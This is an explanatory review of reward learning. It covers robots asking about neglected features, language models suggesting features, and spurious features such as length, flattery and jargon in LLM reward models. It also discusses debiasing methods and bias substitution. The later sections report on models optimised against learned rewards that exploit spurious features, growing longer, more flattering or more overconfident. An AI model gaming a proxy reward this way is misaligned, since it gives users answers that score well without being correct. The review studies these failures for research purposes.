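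A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more that focused on the features the robot named. When one feature was neglected, the robot recovered the true reward faster this way than by asking about features at random. This also helped when two were neglected, but how much depended on which two.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without further guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the neglected feature. The change in reward, on a scale where the worst and best paths are one unit apart, was:

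| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small, and it depended on the separate β values. Without them, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017. When the researchers used separate β values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature may have helped mainly by justifying the researchers' assumptions about what people were attending to.

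When the robot named one feature, people handled the others less consistently, which supports giving those features a low β in the new demonstrations. But people interpreted the request differently. Some showed a safe working distance from the laptop, while others moved as far from it as they could.

The study also does not show whether the method can recognise indifference. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent. In the simulations with irrelevant features, a language model removed those features before the robot asked about any. Merker and colleagues suggest extending the method so that the robot first asks whether a feature matters and requests demonstrations only if it does. That question would address the ambiguity more directly than anything they tested.

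### A different prior for each group

Giving more demonstrations is a burden for someone who struggled with the first ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show the person two paths and ask which is better. The robot starts from the original demonstrations but changes the prior according to whether each feature is well taught, underspecified or irrelevant.

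They first summarise the weights learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution. Let w_t be the weights on the well-taught features, with mean μ_t and covariance matrix S. The new prior is

log P(w) = constant − ½ (w_t − μ_t)ᵀ S⁻¹ (w_t − μ_t) − ½ τ (c₁w₁² + c₂w₂² + …)

The term with S keeps what the demonstrations taught about the well-taught features. The final brackets contain only the irrelevant features and pull their weights towards zero. Underspecified features don't appear in the formula, so the prior is flat for them. The squared weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the flat part bounded.

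The strength of the pull towards zero depends on τ and c. The researchers set τ to the median of 1/variance across the well-taught weights. They ask a language model ten times whether a feature is relevant, and set c to the share of answers that are "irrelevant". A feature goes into the irrelevant group only if c is greater than 0.5.

Here is an invented example for the coffee cup, with each weight given as a mean plus or minus one standard deviation. A positive weight means the person wants more distance.

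| Feature | Group | Weight after demonstrations | New prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to person | Underspecified | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Flat |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The estimated weight on distance to the person looks as precise as the one for the laptop, but it came from demonstrations that didn't account for the person. A uniform sparsity penalty would make the estimate worse by pulling it towards zero along with the weight on the apple.

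### Choosing the next question

The robot picks the pair of paths whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. It draws many possible sets of weights from its current distribution, and calculates the probability p that the person would choose the first path under each set. The value of a question is

information = H(average p) − average H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is, in bits.

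Suppose two paths differ only in their distance to the person. Half of the possible weights give the first path a 90% chance of being chosen, and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1. Each set of weights makes a fairly confident prediction, so the second term is 0.47. The question therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information on average.

If the paths differ only in their distance to the laptop, all the plausible weights might give the first path about a 90% chance of being chosen. The two terms are then nearly equal, so the question would give almost no information about the weights. The same is true if all the weights give it a 50% chance, because the person's answer would be random whichever weights were correct. Since the prior is flat only for underspecified features, the rule mostly selects questions about those.

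The robot can also name the underspecified feature and ask the person to focus on it. When the robot fits the answer, it sets β to zero for every other feature, so the answer affects only the weight on the named feature.

### What the questions achieved

Merker and colleagues tested the prior in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant and four irrelevant features. The researchers left each possible set of one or two relevant features underspecified, which made 20 cases across the two scenes. The comparison method chose questions by the same rule but kept the original estimates from the demonstrations.

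On average, the new prior improved the reward by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed were underspecified. The new prior helps most when people answer only a few questions, because the comparison method has to use its early questions to correct misleading estimates.

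A version that pulled irrelevant weights towards zero but left the underspecified ones alone did better than the comparison method and worse than the full prior. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding bad weight estimates for features that mattered. Summarising the demonstrations as a normal distribution doesn't explain the gain, because on its own it made the results slightly worse.

Twelve people then did two tasks with and without the new prior, and with and without explanations, answering ten questions per task in each condition. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), by about the same amount. The gain from using both was larger than the sum of the separate gains (p = 0.002). This makes sense because the prior leads the robot to ask about the neglected feature, and the explanation leads the person to look at it.

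Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload. But they didn't significantly improve people's sense of how well the questions covered the important parts of the task, and people didn't significantly prefer having explanations.

The robot had the correct grouping of the features throughout this study, and the original demonstrations came from a simulated person. Participants also knew which features mattered before they started. The results show how much the prior and the explanations can help when the grouping is correct, but a real robot would sometimes group the features incorrectly.

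### When the sorting is wrong

If the robot wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate of that feature's weight. This happened with the height above the table in some of the coffee simulations. The prior mean for that weight became zero, and the robot chose worse paths until people's answers replaced the lost information. The mistake leads to extra questions, but the answers tend to correct it because the flat prior makes the robot ask about the feature.

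Wrongly classifying a relevant feature as irrelevant is harder to undo. The prior pulls the feature's weight towards zero about as strongly as the original demonstrations support a typical well-taught weight. It also leaves little uncertainty about the feature, so the robot has little reason to ask about it. If explanations direct people to other features, their answers don't directly affect this feature's weight.

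The prior changes little when the language model's answers disagree. If the model labels a feature irrelevant in six of ten answers, the prior's standard deviation is only 29% larger than if it does so in all ten. The instructions also make the model more likely to wrongly label a feature irrelevant, because they tell it to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to choose "irrelevant" if a feature's effect is unclear. A person with a nut allergy may care a great deal about a bowl that a typical person would ignore.

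Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, measured how often a language model misjudges relevance in a similar task. The model read an instruction to a robot, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marked which of the robot's 19 inputs were relevant. For ambiguous instructions, such as "Stay away", the researchers also tried having a language model first work out the full instruction from a demonstration.

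| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that it marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

With clear instructions, the model included some irrelevant inputs but never missed a relevant one. With ambiguous instructions, it missed about one in ten relevant inputs. After the ambiguous instructions were clarified, it excluded more irrelevant inputs but missed no fewer relevant ones.

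Hwang and colleagues then compared two ways of using these judgments. Setting the supposedly irrelevant inputs to zero worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, because the reward model could never recover an input that the language model had wrongly removed. It worked better to keep all the inputs and penalize the reward model when changing a supposedly irrelevant one changed the reward. Enough evidence can outweigh this penalty.

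For the same reason, giving a feature a prior near zero is safer than deleting it. It would be safer still to show people the features that the language model rejected and ask whether any of them matter, which takes one short question for the four irrelevant objects in the coffee scene.

### Why people still need to weigh features

Explanations can cause a different failure even when the sorting is right. In simulations with one underspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the person answered more questions. Each answer gave information about the named feature but not about its importance relative to the others.

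Suppose the true weights are 0.8 on distance to the laptop and 0.4 on distance to the person. If the robot asks only about the person, its estimate of that weight can grow too large. The squared weights can add up to at most 1, so an estimate of 0.8 for the person would limit the laptop's weight to at most 0.6. The robot would then put keeping away from the person ahead of keeping away from the laptop, although the user wanted the opposite.

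One participant in the user study noticed the problem and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Another preferred to balance the features without help. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

The assistant's raters would face the same difficulty. In ordinary comparisons, the person picks the shorter of two otherwise identical answers about 62% of the time. If the engineers tell the person to look only at length, the person might pick the shorter one every time, and the fitted model would greatly exaggerate the dislike of length. Focused questions can still show whether length matters and in which direction.

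To find out how much length matters, the engineers need pairs in which length and correctness conflict. With the true weights, one extra unit of length cancels out a quarter of a unit of correctness. If the person is evenly split on pairs with this trade-off, the engineers have the right ratio.

### Features that nobody listed

All these methods need the feature to be on the list of candidates. If a low β suggests that a feature is missing, someone still has to identify it.

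People can add features by explaining their choices in their own words. In the flight experiment, however, GPT-4 matched each description to eight known features, so a reason outside those eight would have had no effect on the reward. Engineers should keep the reasons that don't match a known feature and look for repeated ones. If several raters write that an answer is wrong, for example, engineers should add correctness as a feature. For features that are easier to show than describe, people can give the feature traces that Bobu and colleagues developed.

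Language models can also suggest features. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, describe a method called ALGAE that does this in a loop:

1. Fit the reward with the current features and find the path that scores highest.
2. Show a language model this path and the person's demonstration, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
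3. Have the language model write code that calculates the feature, then add it to the list.
4. Fit the reward again, and repeat if the robot's best path is still too far from the demonstration.

The researchers compared ALGAE with asking the language model for all the features at once, asking it for the features and their weights, and learning directly from the robot's raw inputs. This table shows the results for a simulated arm after the relevant objects had moved, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

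| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights | Raw inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup angle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

ALGAE did much better with the laptop but had little or no advantage with the person. Without a demonstration, the language model tended to suggest many irrelevant features, such as the robot's position relative to every object in the room. Comparing two paths and asking for one feature at a time kept the list short.

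In the simulations, the researchers decided when to stop the loop by measuring the distance between the two paths using the true features, which nobody would have in practice. They suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. They acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants, so it is likely to miss unusual preferences.

Engineers could adapt the idea to the assistant by collecting pairs of answers on which raters agree but the reward model makes the wrong prediction. A language model could then suggest what the preferred answers have in common. If correctness is missing from the list, the language model may well suggest bullet points, because they are easy to see and usually accompany correct answers. The engineers should test each suggestion with pairs that differ only in that feature. If bullet points are the only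 difference, raters will pick each answer about half the time.

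## Reward models built on language models, where nobody lists the features

Suppose the assistant's engineers stop counting words and bullet points and build their reward model on a language model. The reward is still a weighted sum, but its features are now the numbers in the network's final hidden state, about 2,000 of them in a small model. The network takes the whole answer as input, so the reward can depend on correctness even if the engineers never thought to include it. But they no longer know which human concepts the reward depends on.

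### Coordinates and concepts

The hidden state may contain a relevant property that the reward doesn't use. The weights may leave it out, or the network may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. They then gave each model four extra numbers: the answer's length, a toxicity score, a marker for refusals and a measure of how closely the answer matches the prompt. ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. All four numbers can be calculated from text the models already had as input, so training had probably left useful information unused. The gain doesn't show that people value these properties, because a spurious feature can improve predictions too.

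A reward model built on a language model takes the text of an answer as input, so it can always pick up irrelevant properties such as length, bold text and flattery. Engineers who list the features by hand can leave length out.

Selecting a few coordinates doesn't select a few concepts. Suppose the person cares only about correctness, with a weight of 2, and the hidden state has two coordinates:

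- first coordinate = correctness + bullet points
- second coordinate = correctness − bullet points

The true reward is the sum of the two coordinates, so predicting it exactly requires both. Correctness and bullet points have a correlation of 0.9, so the first coordinate has a variance of 3.8 and the second only 0.2. In a linear regression, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 removes the second coordinate. The learned reward is then 0.95 × (correctness + bullet points), which gives bullet points the same weight as correctness. The same penalty on the named features would have removed bullet points and left a weight of 1.8 on correctness. An L1 penalty on a network's last layer, like the one Yao and colleagues used, can therefore keep only a few coordinates that still mix relevant and spurious properties.

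### Regressing the reward on labelled properties

One way to find out what a trained model rewards is to score many answers with it and see which properties go with high scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with an open reward model and the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for 19 properties. Two were the ones that the dataset's creators wanted to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

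reward = constant for the pair + sum of (imprint × label) + error

where each label is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A property's imprint is the number of points it adds to the reward when the other labels stay the same.

As the model trained on this dataset, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, eloquence still added about 40% as much reward as harmlessness.

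Imprints are regression weights, so the omitted-variable formula applies to them. If harmless answers often contain an apology and nobody labelled apologies, the imprint of harmlessness also includes any effect apologies have on the model's reward.

Revel and colleagues also found that the trained model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, which they call alignment resistance. Some of this disagreement may reflect noise in the human choices. In the assistant example, the true reward disagrees with 24% of the person's choices because the choices are noisy. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments also suggest noise. They matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on the dataset, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Many of the human choices in the pairs it got wrong both times may have been mistakes or close calls, although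 the two language models could also share a bias.

### Changing one property at a time

Rewriting an answer to change a single property gives more direct evidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way. For each property, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to add the property. Because rewriting can also tidy up an answer, they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the property, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

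They report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the property, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% for four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences, and was above 50% for vagueness and jargon. Across the five properties, the correlation between having more of the property and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

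Miscalibration wouldn't be zero even for a perfect model. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the plainer answer in every pair, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time. A reward model that always prefers the plainer answer would be right about people's tastes and still have a miscalibration of 35%. Skew can hide disagreement, because a model can match people's overall rate while choosing differently in individual pairs. For flattery, the reward models' skew was close to the human one, but their miscalibration was 40.6%.

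Commercial language models used as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 training pairs for the source of the biases. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their data. Part of this amplification occurs even when a model learns the preference correctly. A model that has learned a 54% preference for jargon adds slightly to an answer's score for it, so the answer with jargon scores higher in every pair where nothing else differs.

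Their remedy was to train the models on new pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the property, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The effect varied widely between properties:

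| Property | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method can easily overcorrect. In every new pair, the loser has the property and the winner doesn't, so each pair lowers the property's weight, even if it is already zero or negative. Ties with random labels pull the weight towards zero instead. Before the extra training, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, so the training treated a relevant feature as spurious and weakened a preference that people shared.

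### Looking inside the network

Labels and rewrites can only test properties that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the hidden state itself. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, v₁, v₂ and so on, and approximates each hidden state h by adding up a few of them:

h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Most of the activations z are zero for any one answer. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, each direction v adds its activation times w·v to the reward, where w holds the reward model's final weights. A direction with w·v = 0.4 and an activation of 3 adds 1.2.

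Engineers can list the directions that contribute most to the score, read the answers that activate them, and guess what each direction represents. If a direction seems to represent apologies, they can set its activation to zero and see how the scores change, then add apologies to new answers and see whether the scores rise.

These directions often don't match the concepts that people want to check. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a standard sparse autoencoder on preference pairs and picked the activation that best tracked each of several properties, such as length and confidence. On new pairs, the average correlation between the chosen activations and their properties was only 0.26, or about 7% of the variance. Training the autoencoder with measurements of the properties and with rewritten answers raised the correlation to 0.55, or about 30% of the variance, but someone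 still had to name the properties first.

### Removing a bias

Once engineers have found an unwanted property, they can try to remove its effect without collecting many new human judgments. Three recent methods do this in different parts of the model:

| Where the method acts | What it does | What engineers have to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model's input | Keeps only variables unrelated to the property | A measure of the property |
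| Neurons inside the network | Holds the ones that track the property constant | A formula for the property |
| The final weights | Reduces the reward's correlation with the property | Measurements and rewritten answers |

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, take the first approach. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, and they want a reward based only on the non-spurious ones, which they define as those statistically independent of a measured property, such as length. They prove that unlimited data is enough to separate these from the spurious variables, up to a reversible transformation, if the property takes at least two values and affects the distribution of the spurious variables strongly enough.

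They also prove a version for cases where nobody has measured the spurious property. It uses many raters whose rewards are linear in the hidden variables, and finds the variables that all of them care about. This recovers the non-spurious variables if every rater cares about all of those and no spurious variable influences every rater, so the method will keep flattery if all raters like it.

The definition in the first theorem is the main problem. Correctness correlates with length in the assistant example, so it isn't independent of length and counts as spurious. At most, the method could keep the part of correctness that length doesn't predict.

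Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varied how often it accompanied correct answers in the tests. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second experiment, based on shoe reviews, the figures were 60% and 31%. A reward model that used all of the method's hidden variables, including the spurious ones, reached 55% on the shoe reviews, so most of the gain came from the new representation of the text and only five points came from removing the spurious variables. Removing them had a larger effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

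Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the network while it scores an answer. They measured five properties with simple formulas: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each property and fixed those neurons at their median values. This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons, most of them in the early layers.

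The table shows the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, a test in which the more elaborately formatted answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong:

| Correction | Formatted answer is right | Formatted answer is wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Fixed penalty on length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
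| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off between the first two columns, but here it does so mainly by changing very little. Their search for the best settings selected only about 1,900 of this model's 2.2 million neurons. Subtracting the estimated effect of length made a large difference, but mostly replaced one error with the opposite one.

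Their method did better when they used the corrected rewards to train other language models. With a smaller reward model, Llama-3-8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the fixed length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. But with the same reward model, Gemma-2-9B's win rate fell slightly.

Liu, Miao and colleagues leave the network alone and edit only the final weights. For each property, they calculate C, the list of covariances between the hidden coordinates and the activation that represents the property. The edited weights are

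new w = w − s × (w·C / C·C) × C

where s is the strength of the edit. The reward's covariance with the property is w·C, and an edit with s = 1 reduces it to zero. The researchers choose the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount. For each new dataset, they then apply the edits for the properties that most affect its scores, which doesn't require any new human choices.

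They compared the edits with further training by RRM, the earlier method that adds neutral pairs. Average accuracy for five reward models was:

| Test | Original | RRM | Edited weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gain is largest on pairs selected because style conflicts with the human choice, but it raises the models' accuracy only to chance level. A model that unfairly penalised style would also score well on these pairs.

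The researchers therefore also trained language models on the original and edited rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B's answers were of the same quality with both rewards, but shorter and less flattering with the edited one. These results are more convincing than the accuracy figures because they show what happens when a language model optimises the edited reward.

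### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward can lead the optimised model to exploit another. Spurious features are often correlated, so changing the weight of one affects how much optimisation changes the others.

We can see this in an invented example. The person cares only about correctness, but the learned reward gives length a weight of 0.5, confidence a weight of 0.4 and correctness no weight. In this assistant's answers, length has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. It has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, because cautious answers contain more qualifications and so are longer. Confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with correctness.

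If the features are normally distributed, optimisation with a KL penalty changes a feature's average by the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by the correlation between its feature and the one in question. A constant that depends on the strength of the penalty is set to 1 here. If the engineers remove the weight on length, the results are:

| Feature | Average change before the correction | Average change after it |
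| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | +0.26 | −0.24 |
| Confidence | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Correctness | +0.13 | −0.12 |

The weight on confidence is 0.4 both before and after the correction. Before the correction, the reward for length limited confidence, since longer answers are less confident. Without that reward, confidence rises four times as much and correctness falls.

The outcome depends on the assistant as well as on the reward model. Suppose another assistant's long answers tend to be wrong, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and correctness, and its confidence is unrelated to either. Before the correction, optimisation lowers its average correctness by 0.25. After the correction, optimisation leaves correctness unchanged. Confidence rises by 0.40 in both cases, so the same correction is a clear success for this assistant.

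Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Engineers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. The researchers construct four starting language models for which every score on that set is identical, even scores that use the true reward. After optimisation, the correction works without side effects for one model, works with a side effect for another, shifts the bias for the third, and only lowers the true reward for the last.

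They also demonstrated the problem in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times. As the penalty increased to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without a length penalty caused neither change.

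This shows that the penalty did harm, but it's less clear that overconfidence was the cause. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may also have led the model to leave out words that helped it reach or express the right answer. Flattery didn't change significantly, although the researchers had linked it to length elsewhere. Among 14,375 responses to people who described their own bad behaviour, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

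They also retested a published correction that subtracts the estimated effect of length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. But among answers to the same prompt, the correction made four of the five reward models favour shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The pooled figure is therefore misleading for choosing the best of several answers, which involves comparing answers to the same prompt.

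They propose testing a correction by optimising against it. This involves running best-of-n sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning with at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. None of the 30 papers they surveyed on correcting such biases reported all the evidence needed to rule out substitution.

They prove that this kind of test can distinguish the possible outcomes, but the proof assumes that engineers know the true reward and have a complete list of the spurious features. A bias that nobody measures can still grow unnoticed. Their definition of a clean success is also stricter than most engineers would want. It requires every other spurious feature to stay the same, so a length correction that also reduced flattery wouldn't qualify. The practical advice doesn't depend on that definition,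 and following it would catch many failures that a fixed test set misses.

### Is length a bias?

Most of these methods try to remove the effect of length from the reward. This omits a relevant feature for anyone who cares about length, such as the assistant's user, who dislikes long answers, or someone else who might value them for their detail.

The editing formula shows what can go wrong. Suppose the hidden coordinates are simply correctness, length and bullet points, and the reward model has learned the true weights exactly. The engineers notice that its scores rise with length, and apply the edit at full strength to remove the correlation:

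| Person | True weights on correctness, length and bullet points | Weights after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mildly dislikes length | 2, −0.5, 0 | 1.83, −0.84, −0.15 |
| Mildly likes length | 2, 0.5, 0 | 1.48, −0.53, −0.46 |

Both original rewards correlate with length, partly because correct answers tend to be longer. Removing the correlation exaggerates the first person's dislike of length and gives the second person a reward with the wrong sign. Liu, Miao and colleagues limit how much accuracy can be lost, which would probably make the edit weaker. Still, a reward that correlates with length isn't necessarily biased.

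Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length can be partly informative. They say engineers can fix a correction that is too strong by weakening it, but that this usually doesn't work when the correction removes something people value. To tell whether length is relevant, engineers need to know how a person's choice would change if only the length changed.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out assumptions under which ordinary comparisons can answer such questions. Applied to length, the main ones are:

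- The features in the model capture everything about the prompt and answers that affects the choice.
- Every combination of those features can occur, including short answers that are correct and long ones that are wrong.
- Nothing about the raters affects both which answers they see and which they prefer.

The last assumption often fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts may ask harder questions, receive longer answers and also prefer more detail. Length would then look valuable to everyone in the data, although only the experts wanted it. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents this.

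Accuracy can suffer even when the second assumption holds, if it holds only weakly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on simulated choices that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. When the two properties had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, accuracy was 67.8% on pairs with a similar correlation but 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback, the public dataset they used, is 0.63.

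Engineers can avoid relying on these assumptions by changing length themselves. They can have people compare a shorter and a longer version of the same answer on randomly assigned prompts, as they would to check a supposed tie. An even split suggests length is spurious, while a clear preference for the shorter version means the reward model should keep its negative weight on length.

If raters prefer the longer version, they may value length itself or take it as a sign of care and accuracy. The engineers can repeat the comparison after telling raters that a specialist found both versions equally correct. If the preference disappears, raters were using length as a clue to correctness, and the reward model shouldn't give length separate credit. If it persists, they probably prefer the longer answer for another reason, such as its tone or clearer explanations. The engineers would have to vary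 those separately too, because rewriting an answer rarely changes only its length.

The engineers should also run the test separately for different tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of summaries and creative writing, where the best length differs. People might prefer shorter summaries and longer stories, and the two effects could cancel in the pooled results. The engineers would then conclude that length doesn't matter, although it matters for both tasks.
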